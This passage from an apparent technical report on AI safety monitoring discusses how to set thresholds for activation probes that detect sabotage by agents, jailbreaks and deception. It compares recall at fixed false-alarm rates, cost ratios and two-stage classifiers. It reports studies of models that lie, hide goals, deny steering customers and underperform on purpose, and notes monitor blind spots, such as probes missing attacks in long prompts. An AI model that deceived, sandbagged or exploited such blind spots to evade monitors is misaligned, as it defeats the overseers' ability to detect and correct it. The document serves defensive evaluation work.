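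The researchers score a step by appending a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" and writing the agent's answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. If the agent has been working on a side task, "No" is a lie, and the probe learned to recognise lies.

The table compares a probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The probe combines activations from several layers and many tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 read each transcript as text, without the agent's private reasoning.

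| Agent | Probe AUROC | Haiku AUROC | Probe recall at 1% FPR | Haiku recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

On the Qwen agent, the two monitors have almost the same AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many positive steps once false alarms are capped, so AUROC understates its advantage. Part of that advantage comes from the form of the scores. The text monitors scored suspicion from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted refusals as 100. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score to 4.6 to 11.9% of negative steps, including steps its provider blocked. Any threshold that flagged a step therefore put its FPR above 1%. Its recall at 1% FPR was zero, despite AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96.

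The choice of probe matters too. On SHADE-Arena, another set of agent tasks, the same probe caught 64.5% of positive steps from Kimi K3 at 1% FPR, while GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% and an ensemble of simple linear probes caught only 16.4%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, though, the linear ensemble caught more than any other detector.

These figures are hard to apply to deployment for three reasons. First, the researchers set each threshold on the same negative steps they used for testing. BashArena had at least 18,000 of these steps per agent, so chance had little influence on the threshold, but a threshold fitted to those tasks might not suit others. Second, they chose the side-task question for BashArena because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. Third, that question names the behaviour being tested, and for one probe it raised AUROC by 0.12 over a more general question.

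The remaining difficulty is that alarms are counted per step. The Qwen runs averaged 66 steps, so an FPR of 1% means about two false alarms for every three honest runs of that length. Per-step recall is also a poor guide to how many sabotage attempts go unnoticed, because every step after the side task begins counts as positive, even a harmless one, and a single flagged step may be enough to start an investigation. *Telling FIBS* warns that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments, but still recommends probes for monitoring risky models because they take so little compute to run.

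### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's activations. They used four chat models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and twelve published families of jailbreaks. One detector was an ordinary linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. Another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers set the thresholds on about 1,000 real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset and measured the FPR on 500 others.

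The table compares the probe and MTK. Each figure is a mean over the twelve families.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, MTK | Recall at 1%, probe | Recall at 1%, MTK | Recall at 5%, probe | Recall at 5%, MTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 36.3% | 12.5% | 70.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 0.962 | 41.6% | 17.4% | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 0.943 | 28.6% | 16.0% | 50.6% | 60.8% |
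| Vicuna | 0.889 | 0.912 | 18.8% | 36.9% | 40.3% | 55.4% |

At the 1% cap, the highest mean recall of any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest mean AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but its recall was only 17.4% at that cap, though it was ahead at the 5% cap. MTK's 36.9% recall on Vicuna at the 1% cap is inflated, because its measured FPR there was 2.0%, twice the intended rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar gap between AUROC and recall in monitors for agents, one of which had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of 64% at a certified 5% FPR.

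Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two causes of low recall. One is a ranking failure, in which attacks don't reliably score higher than harmless prompts. For the SAA family of attacks, the linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.090 on the same model, so harmless prompts nearly always outscored the attacks. Moving the threshold can't fix a ranking failure, so the detector needs different training data or a different method.

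In an operating-point failure, the attacks outscore most harmless prompts but not the highest-scoring few, which determine the threshold. MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, yet it caught no SAA prompts under a 1% cap on false positives. At a measured FPR of 5.4% it caught 11.4% of the attacks, and at 7.6% it caught all of them, so the other 88.6% scored between those two thresholds. A team operating at the 5.4% threshold could catch every SAA attack if it could handle about 40% more false alarms.

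Such gaps appeared in 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, each of which had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a recall below 20% at the 5% cap. Which family was weak also varied. MTK caught 10.8% of the AutoDAN family on Mistral but 74% to 96% on the other models. A baseline that reads only the text caught every SAA prompt at 1% FPR on three of the four models, although its mean recall over all families was at most 17%. A combination of detectors could cover more families than any one of them, but it has to stay under the same cap, as the combined detector in *AgentDecept* shows.

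Adding examples of a missed family can raise recall for that family but lower it for others. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then resetting the threshold, raised recall for SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered mean recall for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and mean recall for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

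All of these attacks were public and nobody had adapted them to the detectors, so recall could be even lower against a determined attacker. But recall here counts attack prompts, many of which may have produced nothing dangerous. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated grader had marked harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Neither caveat is a reason to prefer AUROC, which was computed on the same attacks and labels.

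### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

The results above use thresholds set on real user prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% FPR. With these thresholds, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 was close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, its FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models.

The linear probe had the same problem:

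| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Mean recall, Dolly threshold | Mean recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who tested the Llama-2 probe only on curated prompts and attacks could report a recall of 95% at a nominal 5% FPR. On real traffic, the same threshold would flag about one harmless prompt in five. In the worked example, which has 99,900 honest conversations, that would mean nearly 20,000 false alarms instead of the expected 5,000. Resetting the threshold to bring the FPR back to about 5% cuts recall from 95% to 70.5%.

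The FPR is too high because Dolly prompts score lower than real ones, which puts the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, the harmless examples used to build the detector included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly was an especially easy test. Chance in a sample of 200 can't explain most of the excess, since it might plausibly produce an FPR of only up to about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave a lower FPR than setting it on Dolly.

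The Dolly thresholds also failed on WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, where the FPR exceeded the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of model and detector, counting the text-only baseline. Some of those apparent false alarms might be real attacks that nobody had labelled, as with the ecologists' pseudo-absences, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds transferred better between the two collections of real prompts, though still imperfectly. A safety team would do better to set its threshold on a sample of its own traffic, then check the FPR on a separate sample.

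Ben-Ami and colleagues' video probe had the same problem, which also limits comparisons between published results. The 1% false-alarm rate is measured on ordinary chat in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, on steps in agent tasks in *Telling FIBS*, and on neutral turns in *AgentDecept*. A probe with higher recall at one of these rates isn't necessarily better than a probe with lower recall at another.

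### Recall by kind of deception

Deception has no agreed list of families, but recall varies just as much between kinds of deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe separated deceptive responses from truthful ones almost perfectly when the model had been instructed to deceive. It barely detected spontaneous deception, which arose without an instruction. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses for Llama-3.1-8B were spontaneous, as were 122 of the 2,928 for Llama-3.3-70B. A detector that caught every instructed case and no spontaneous ones would therefore have a pooled recall of 91% on the smaller model and 96% on the larger, despite missing the cases a safety team mostly wants to catch.

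Natarajan and colleagues measured the variation on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. They compared the generic honest-or-deceptive instruction pair of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with pairs that each describe one type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Generic pair | Best targeted pair |
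|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The targeted pairs raised AUROC by an average of 0.108 over the ten datasets. But the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results, so a developer could get this gain by always choosing the best pair. The ICML conference version, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reports a gain of only 0.032 for a single probe used on all datasets. It recommends that organisations decide which threats worry them most and match their probes to those.

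Even the best pair may be far from useful as an alarm. An AUROC of 0.697 would mean a recall of only about 5% at 1% FPR if the scores for both classes followed bell curves of equal spread. The activations do contain the information, since probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But probes trained on simple facts transfer poorly to other settings, and a developer rarely has real examples of the deception that matters most.

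The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which means it scored honest answers above lies more often than not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests one way this can happen in probes trained only on tasks where the model is expected to tell the truth. In such data, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe may learn to track either one. If a later task calls for a false answer, a probe that tracks the expected answer will treat that false answer as true.

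In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. Here too, the probes often tracked whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely the response was, rather than whether the response was true.

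Fine-tuned language models have the same difficulty as probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, retrained whole Gemma-3 language models to classify whether a response was a lie. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Models trained on other kinds of lie were nearly unable to detect deliberate underperformance. Some of the gap may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

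Hopkins and colleagues found that mixing more kinds of lie into the training data didn't help with new ones. In *Telling FIBS*, however, more data kept improving detection of sabotage, which wasn't in the training set, with no sign of levelling off. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle whether adding training data helps with unfamiliar cases. *Telling FIBS* used far more examples and much larger models, and trained small probes on the models' activations, while Hopkins and colleagues retrained their models on about 5,000 examples per kind of lie.

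The studies also measured different things, and for hidden goals the choice of test affects the results. Cooney and colleagues had found that earlier detectors performed close to chance on models trained to conceal something. *Telling FIBS* used seven of those models and added an eighth, with a separate probe for each. AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperforms at maths. The test included only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had also flagged, which may have left out harder cases. Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny a lie gave about the same median AUROC as the probes, 0.91.

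The added model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at 2% FPR. When it identified the user as a free-tier customer, with whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe shouldn't flag it. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have found almost nothing. Pooling equal numbers of denials from both tiers would give a recall of 48% and hide the difference between them.

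## How should the costs of misses and false alarms set the threshold?

The best threshold depends on how rare the concept is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Teams often cap false alarms at a round number such as 1% without calculating whether it suits their case. Rough estimates of both factors are enough to choose a threshold, and sometimes to see that acting on a probe's alarms would do more harm than good.

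### From rates to workload

The probe in the worked example flags 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, and 90 of those are actually deceptive. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 91 hours, or about an hour for each deceptive conversation found. With an FPR of 0.1% and the same recall, it would take about 16 hours.

The workload also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, considers a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. An FPR of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. To keep the workload the same, a probe that scores every turn therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that scores whole conversations.

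Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated how a detector of failed agent runs performs when failures are rare. Their agents served airline and retail customers, and most failures were silent, meaning the agent stopped before finishing the task but reported no error. The detector measures how far an agent's activations are from those of successful runs, and adds signals from tool errors and the text. At a 10% FPR, it caught 63% of failures. Its precision on the test data was 98%, but 87% of the test runs had failed. The table applies the same recall and FPR to lower failure rates.

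| Share of runs that fail | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Real failures among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (test data) | 564 | 552 | 98% |
| 5% | 127 | 32 | 25% |
| 1% | 105 | 6 | 6% |

When the failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the detector finds 80% fewer failures, but the team's workload falls by 17%. Naagarajan and Streif advise setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review rather than to replace that review.

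How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. Raghav (*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, 2026) trained a probe to predict when an AI agent, under pressure from another agent, is about to reveal a secret. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless model calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. A person could review the flagged calls one at a time with little effort. But an episode contains many calls, so halting the agent at the first alarm would stop most harmless episodes.

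### Expected cost and the best threshold

Write C_M for the cost of a miss and C_F for the cost of a false alarm. With prevalence p, recall r and an FPR of f, a random conversation is a missed positive with probability p(1 − r) and a false alarm with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore

expected cost per conversation = p(1 − r) × C_M + (1 − p)f × C_F

The two costs affect the choice of threshold only through their ratio, k = C_M / C_F, so it's simplest to set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and the cost of a miss to k. In the worked example, the probe's 10 misses and 999 false alarms cost 10k + 999. Never flagging anything gives 100 misses, which cost 100k, and flagging everything gives 99,900 false alarms, which cost 99,900. The probe has a lower total cost than either if a miss is between about 11 and 9,890 times as bad as a false alarm.

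Accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, so it corresponds to k = 1. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%.

The best threshold is easy to find if the probe outputs accurate probabilities. Suppose a conversation has probability x of being deceptive. Leaving it alone costs x × C_M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − x) × C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

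x > C_F / (C_F + C_M) = 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (k = 100), the threshold is about 1%. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because the probability x already accounts for it. But a probe trained on an even mix of examples with and without the concept produces scores that don't reflect the concept's real prevalence. If that prevalence is 0.1%, keeping the probe's default threshold of 0.5 amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

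For scores that aren't probabilities, the same reasoning applies to small movements of the threshold. Lowering it a little adds Δr to recall and Δf to the FPR. This is worthwhile if p × Δr × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × Δf × C_F, or

Δr / Δf > (1 − p) / (p × k)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which normally falls as the threshold drops. The best threshold is where the slope equals the right side. With a prevalence of 0.1% and k = 100, the right side is about 10, so the team should stop lowering the threshold when another 0.1 percentage points of FPR would add less than one percentage point of recall.

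The next table applies this to the worked example's probe, assuming the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. Costs are measured in false alarms per 100,000 conversations.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best FPR | Recall there | Cost at best FPR | Cost at 1% FPR | Cost of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 70% | 400 | 1,099 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.73% | 88% | 1,950 | 1,999 | 10,000 |
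| 1,000 | 3.6% | 96% | 7,100 | 10,999 | 100,000 |

In the first row, the probe at 1% FPR is worse than no probe, but a higher threshold makes it much better than no probe. A poor result at one operating point may therefore mean only that the threshold is wrong.

A team can also start from a cap on false alarms and work out the cost ratio it implies. For this probe, a 1% cap is the best choice if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 0.1% cap is best if a miss is about 10 times as bad. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes two approaches, maximising detection within a false-alarm cap and maximising declared benefits minus costs. It uses a cap because its experiments didn't measure the costs of false reviews and blocks. A cap is easier to agree on, but a team that sets one should check whether it accepts the implied cost ratio.

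### Net benefit

A team can usually estimate how bad a false alarm is from the time it takes to review. It is much harder to estimate how bad it is to miss a plan to do harm, and doctors have a similar difficulty with missed cancers. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, starts from how sure someone would need to be before acting. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because at 20% risk a biopsy is four times as likely to be unnecessary as to find cancer.

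If t is this threshold probability and n is the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The fraction t / (1 − t) converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices*, a study of how to decide which women to refer to a cancer specialist, expresses it as an exchange rate, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. The idea is much older than decision curves. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to a formula by Peirce that assigns a profit to every correct positive and a loss to every false one. Peirce also proposed recall minus FPR.

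For a probe, let w be the number of false alarms that a team would accept for one real catch. On a fixed set of conversations, net benefit is then

real catches − false alarms / w

If the team accepts 100 false alarms per catch, the worked example's net benefit is 90 − 999 / 100 ≈ 80, so the probe is as useful as one that catches 80 deceptive conversations with no false alarms. If the team accepts only 10, the net benefit is 90 − 999 / 10 = −9.9, which is worse than having no probe.

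We can also use net benefit to choose between this probe and one that flags fewer conversations, catching 30 deceptive ones with 100 false alarms. Comparing the two on kappa, F1 and MCC did not settle which was better.

| False alarms acceptable per catch | Worked example | Quieter probe | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −410 | −20 | −49,850 | 0 |
| 10 | −9.9 | 20 | −9,890 | 0 |
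| 15 | 23 | 23 | −6,560 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 29 | −899 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 89.9 | 30.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

The quieter probe is better for a team that would accept between about 3 and 15 false alarms per catch. Above 15 the original probe is better, and below 3 neither is worth using at these thresholds. The team doesn't need an exact figure, since the original is the better choice for any answer from 20 to several thousand.

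A decision curve plots net benefit against t, commonly with lines for treating everyone and treating no one (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025). The t axis usually runs from 0 to 1, which puts every w above 10 in the leftmost 9%. A curve for a rare danger is therefore easier to read with w on a logarithmic scale.

Net benefit and expected cost always rank probes in the same order because, as Flores and colleagues prove, each is a rescaled version of the other. In this report's notation, net benefit per conversation equals p − (expected cost / C_M).

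They recommend net benefit when the cost ratio is known and each decision is independent, and precision or recall over a fixed number of top-ranked cases when a team can act on only that many. If the ratio is uncertain, one option is to average the cost over many ratios with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and true labels. It gives equal weight to every value of 1 / (1 + k) from 0 to 1 and assumes the user picks the best threshold for each.

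But that range includes many ratios that nobody would choose, an objection that *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* raised in medicine. The problem is worse for rare dangers, because the Brier score gives only 8% of its weight to ratios above 11, where the worked example's operating point becomes worth using. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version of the score that averages over a limited range. For example, a safety team that puts the ratio between 20 and 500 would average over thresholds from 0.2% to 4.8%.

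### When acting on alarms does harm

Setting net benefit to zero gives the highest FPR at which a probe is still worth using:

break-even FPR = recall × w × p / (1 − p)

In the worked example, the break-even false positive rate (FPR) is 0.9% if 10 false alarms are acceptable per catch and 9% if 100 are. At a given recall, it is almost proportional to prevalence, so if deception became ten times rarer, these rates would fall to about 0.09% and 0.9%.

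*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied a formula of this kind to monitors that predict when a simulated robot will fail its task. An alarm stopped the robot and made it start again. The formula also includes the time of the alarm, since a late alarm saves less. Failures were far from rare in the two main settings (14% and 11% of attempts), but the highest acceptable FPR was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately.

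One real monitor, which counts the steps since the robot last moved appreciably, caught 88% of failures in the first setting. It caught them at step 133 of 220 on average, which lowered its break-even FPR to 1.0%. The researchers had aimed for an FPR of 5%, but on new data it was 7.3%. That is above the break-even rate, so using the monitor was worse than ignoring it.

One study compared several monitors using five metrics of detection and timing, three of which were versions of AUROC. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on the alarms had a lower cost than never intervening.

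These limits are so strict because a miss in this experiment did little harm. All the failures were timeouts, so stopping one early saved at most about a quarter of the cost of a restart, while a false alarm led to a whole restart and another attempt. The limits are therefore a poor guide for a probe that looks for dangerous behaviour, where a miss may be far worse than a false alarm. More generally, a monitor's value depends on what is done when it raises an alarm. When alarms triggered a scripted recovery attempt instead of a restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, with no change to the monitors.

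### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Few developers publish the costs they assume, but Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the weights they used for the Gemini probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data:

error = (5 × miss rate + 2 × FPR on hard negatives + 50 × FPR on ordinary traffic) / 57

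Each of the three rates is an average over several datasets. The hard negatives are harmless questions about computer security that resemble attacks. The researchers gave ordinary traffic a weight of 50 because they almost never want to flag it, while flagging a hard negative now and then is acceptable. They apply the same formula to test data to get the test error, their main metric for comparing probes.

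The weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But they multiply rates, and expected cost multiplies the miss rate by p × C_M and the FPR by (1 − p) × C_F. Treating misses and false alarms on ordinary traffic as one term each, the weights match if

(p × C_M) / ((1 − p) × C_F) = 5 / 50

At 0.1% prevalence, C_M / C_F is 0.1 × 999, or about 100, so the metric treats a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be about 10 at 1% prevalence and about 1,000 at 0.01%. A reader therefore needs both the weights on error rates and the prevalence to work out how a developer values the two mistakes.

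Whether 2 is the right weight for hard negatives also depends on how common they are. If all false alarms were equally serious, weights of 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary prompts would suit traffic with one hard negative for every 25 ordinary prompts. If hard negatives are more common than that, a false alarm on a hard negative counts for less in the metric than one on an ordinary prompt.

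The linear probe with mean pooling had a test error of only 6.18%, even though it missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks and 63% of attacks spread over several turns. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an error of 5 / 57, or 8.8%. The long prompts are only one of five attack datasets, so missing every attack in them adds just 1.75 percentage points to the error, the same as flagging an extra 4% of long ordinary prompts.

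| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| 20-head probe with maximum pooling | 6.5% | 0.0% | 4.50% |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The attention probe ranks above a probe that caught every attack in long prompts. That may be the right order if false alarms on ordinary traffic are as harmful as the weights imply. But an attacker who learned that the attention probe misses some attacks in long prompts could put every request in a long prompt, and the average miss rate would no longer describe the attacks the probe faces.

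The same researchers used the largest of several weighted error rates, instead of the average, in an automated search for better probe designs. With the maximum, a probe can't make up for failing on one kind of attack by doing well on the others. Their paper also reports each dataset's error beside the average, which makes such a failure visible.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to fewer false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They then changed the weight once, to 5, and published both sets of results. At 0.1% prevalence, the old weight makes a miss only about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, a probe that never flagged anything would have had an error of 1.9%, and the linear probe, which missed every attack in the long prompts, had an error of 1.63%.

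Changing the weights reversed one important comparison. Under the old weights, the probe they later selected had a lower test error than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.88% against 1.32%). Under the new ones, the probe's error was higher (2.64% against 2.04%), even though its threshold had been reset for the new weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a yes-or-no answer, so its decisions were the same under both sets of weights. Which of the two is better therefore depends on how heavily misses are weighted. A developer who sets the weights before looking at the results can't be suspected of choosing them to favour one of the two.

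The researchers also tried a hard cap on the false positive rate, but found it confusing because small changes could move a probe across the cap.

### Why a first-stage probe needs high recall

A false alarm matters much less if it only triggers another automatic check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks. A linear probe reads every exchange between a user and the model. If the probe's score is above a threshold, a fine-tuned language model reads the exchange too, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

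Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had made the final decision, it would have refused about one exchange in 18, which would be intolerable. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags were correct, so 0.05% is a flag rate, but even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%.

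The researchers chose thresholds to suit the different roles of the two stages. When they compared single classifiers, they set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In an earlier two-stage version, they set the second stage's threshold the same way, but lowered the first stage's threshold until it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. The first stage then passed about 10% of traffic to the second.

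The arithmetic of two stages explains why. A positive must pass both to be caught, so

overall recall = first-stage recall × share of escalated positives that the second stage flags

overall FPR = first-stage FPR × share of escalated negatives that the second stage flags

The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover positives that the first stage missed. If the first stage catches 60% of deceptive conversations, the system can't catch more than 60%. If the team instead lowers the threshold of the worked example's probe until its FPR is 5.5%, recall rises to 98%, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal spread. The table adds a second stage that flags 92% of the deceptive conversations it receives and 1% of the honest ones.

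| | Probe alone at 1% FPR | First stage at 5.5% FPR | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations flagged | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 999 | 5,495 | 55 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1.8% | 62% |

The two-stage system catches as many deceptive conversations as the probe alone, with about one eighteenth of the false alarms. The cost formula also supports a low threshold for the first stage. If an automatic check costs a hundredth as much as a human review, k is 100 times larger for the first stage than for a probe that alerts people directly, and the best threshold is correspondingly lower. Precision still matters, and it matters more when the second stage costs more to run. Anthropic's system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a larger classifier on every exchange.

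These figures assume that the second stage can identify the first stage's false alarms. If both stages flag the same honest conversations, the second will remove few of them. In Anthropic's tests on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other, which suggests that a probe and a text classifier make somewhat different mistakes. Raghav had less success with agents, where most harmless episodes were halted and a second check of the text didn't solve the problem.

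The second stage doesn't have to check every alarm. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds, which accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. This design suits a probe whose highest scores are reliable. For a rare concept, even the highest scores may be mostly false alarms, in which case it is safer to check them too.

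### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

A company may want to know how common deception is rather than which conversations contain it. The share of conversations that the probe flags can greatly overestimate this. In the worked example, the probe flags 1.089% of conversations, about 11 times the true prevalence.

If the probe's recall and FPR are known, the estimate can be corrected. The flag rate q combines correct and false alarms:

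q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

It is also the denominator of the precision formula. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the worked example it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. The table shows how the estimate changes if the company has measured the probe's error rates slightly wrongly. The probe flags 1.089% of conversations in every row.

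| Assumed FPR | Assumed recall | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.100% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.212% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.012% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.113% |
| 1.0% | 50% | 0.182% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, because the error is as large as the prevalence. Test sets can only approximate the FPR, and it often changes from one kind of traffic to another. A large error in recall does less damage because it only rescales the estimate. A negative estimate means that the assumed FPR is too high for this traffic or the sample is too small, and rounding it up to zero would hide this.

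A stricter threshold makes the prevalence estimate much less sensitive to errors in the FPR. Under the bell-curve assumption, the worked example's probe has a recall of about 46% at an FPR of 0.01%, and flags about 56 conversations in 100,000. If the company again overstates the FPR by a tenth, as 0.011%, the estimate is 0.098% instead of 0.1%. This threshold would miss more than half of the deceptive conversations, so it's a poor choice for an alarm. A prevalence estimate can correct for those misses as long as recall is known, but recall at a strict threshold depends heavily on how obvious the positives are. If real deception is subtler than the test examples and the true recall is only 23%, the estimate will be about half the true figure.

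The company can avoid relying on the FPR by having people check the alarms. If they confirm that 90 of the 1,089 are real, dividing 90 by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of 100 deceptive conversations. They could also check a random sample of 200 alarms, of which about 17 would be real, and scale that count up to all 1,089. Both methods still need an accurate figure for recall and labels that reviewers can agree on.

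Changes in prevalence are easier to measure than its level. If the flag rate rises by 0.089 percentage points from one month to the next and the FPR stays the same, prevalence has risen by 0.089 / 0.89, or 0.1 percentage points. An error in the assumed FPR barely affects this estimate. But a new product or a new kind of user can change the FPR by more than that, so the company should check a sample of the alarms before concluding that its model has become more deceptive.

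## How much test data does a claim about a rare concept need?

Recall and FPR are estimates from a finite test set, so any cost, threshold or prevalence figure that depends on them is uncertain too. Recall uses only the positives and FPR only the negatives, and the number of examples in each class limits how precisely a test can measure the corresponding rate. A test set of 100,000 conversations with ten positives therefore gives a precise estimate of FPR but a very rough estimate of recall.

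### Positives and recall

At the strictest of their caps on false alarms, Zhang and colleagues caught 7 of 37 falsified reports, a recall of 18.9%. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit such a result reasonably well. Here it runs from roughly 10% to 34%, so the probe might catch one such report in ten or one in three. (That range comes from Wilson's formula. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 8% to 35%.)

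The next table shows the interval for a measured recall of 90%.

| Positives in the test set | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
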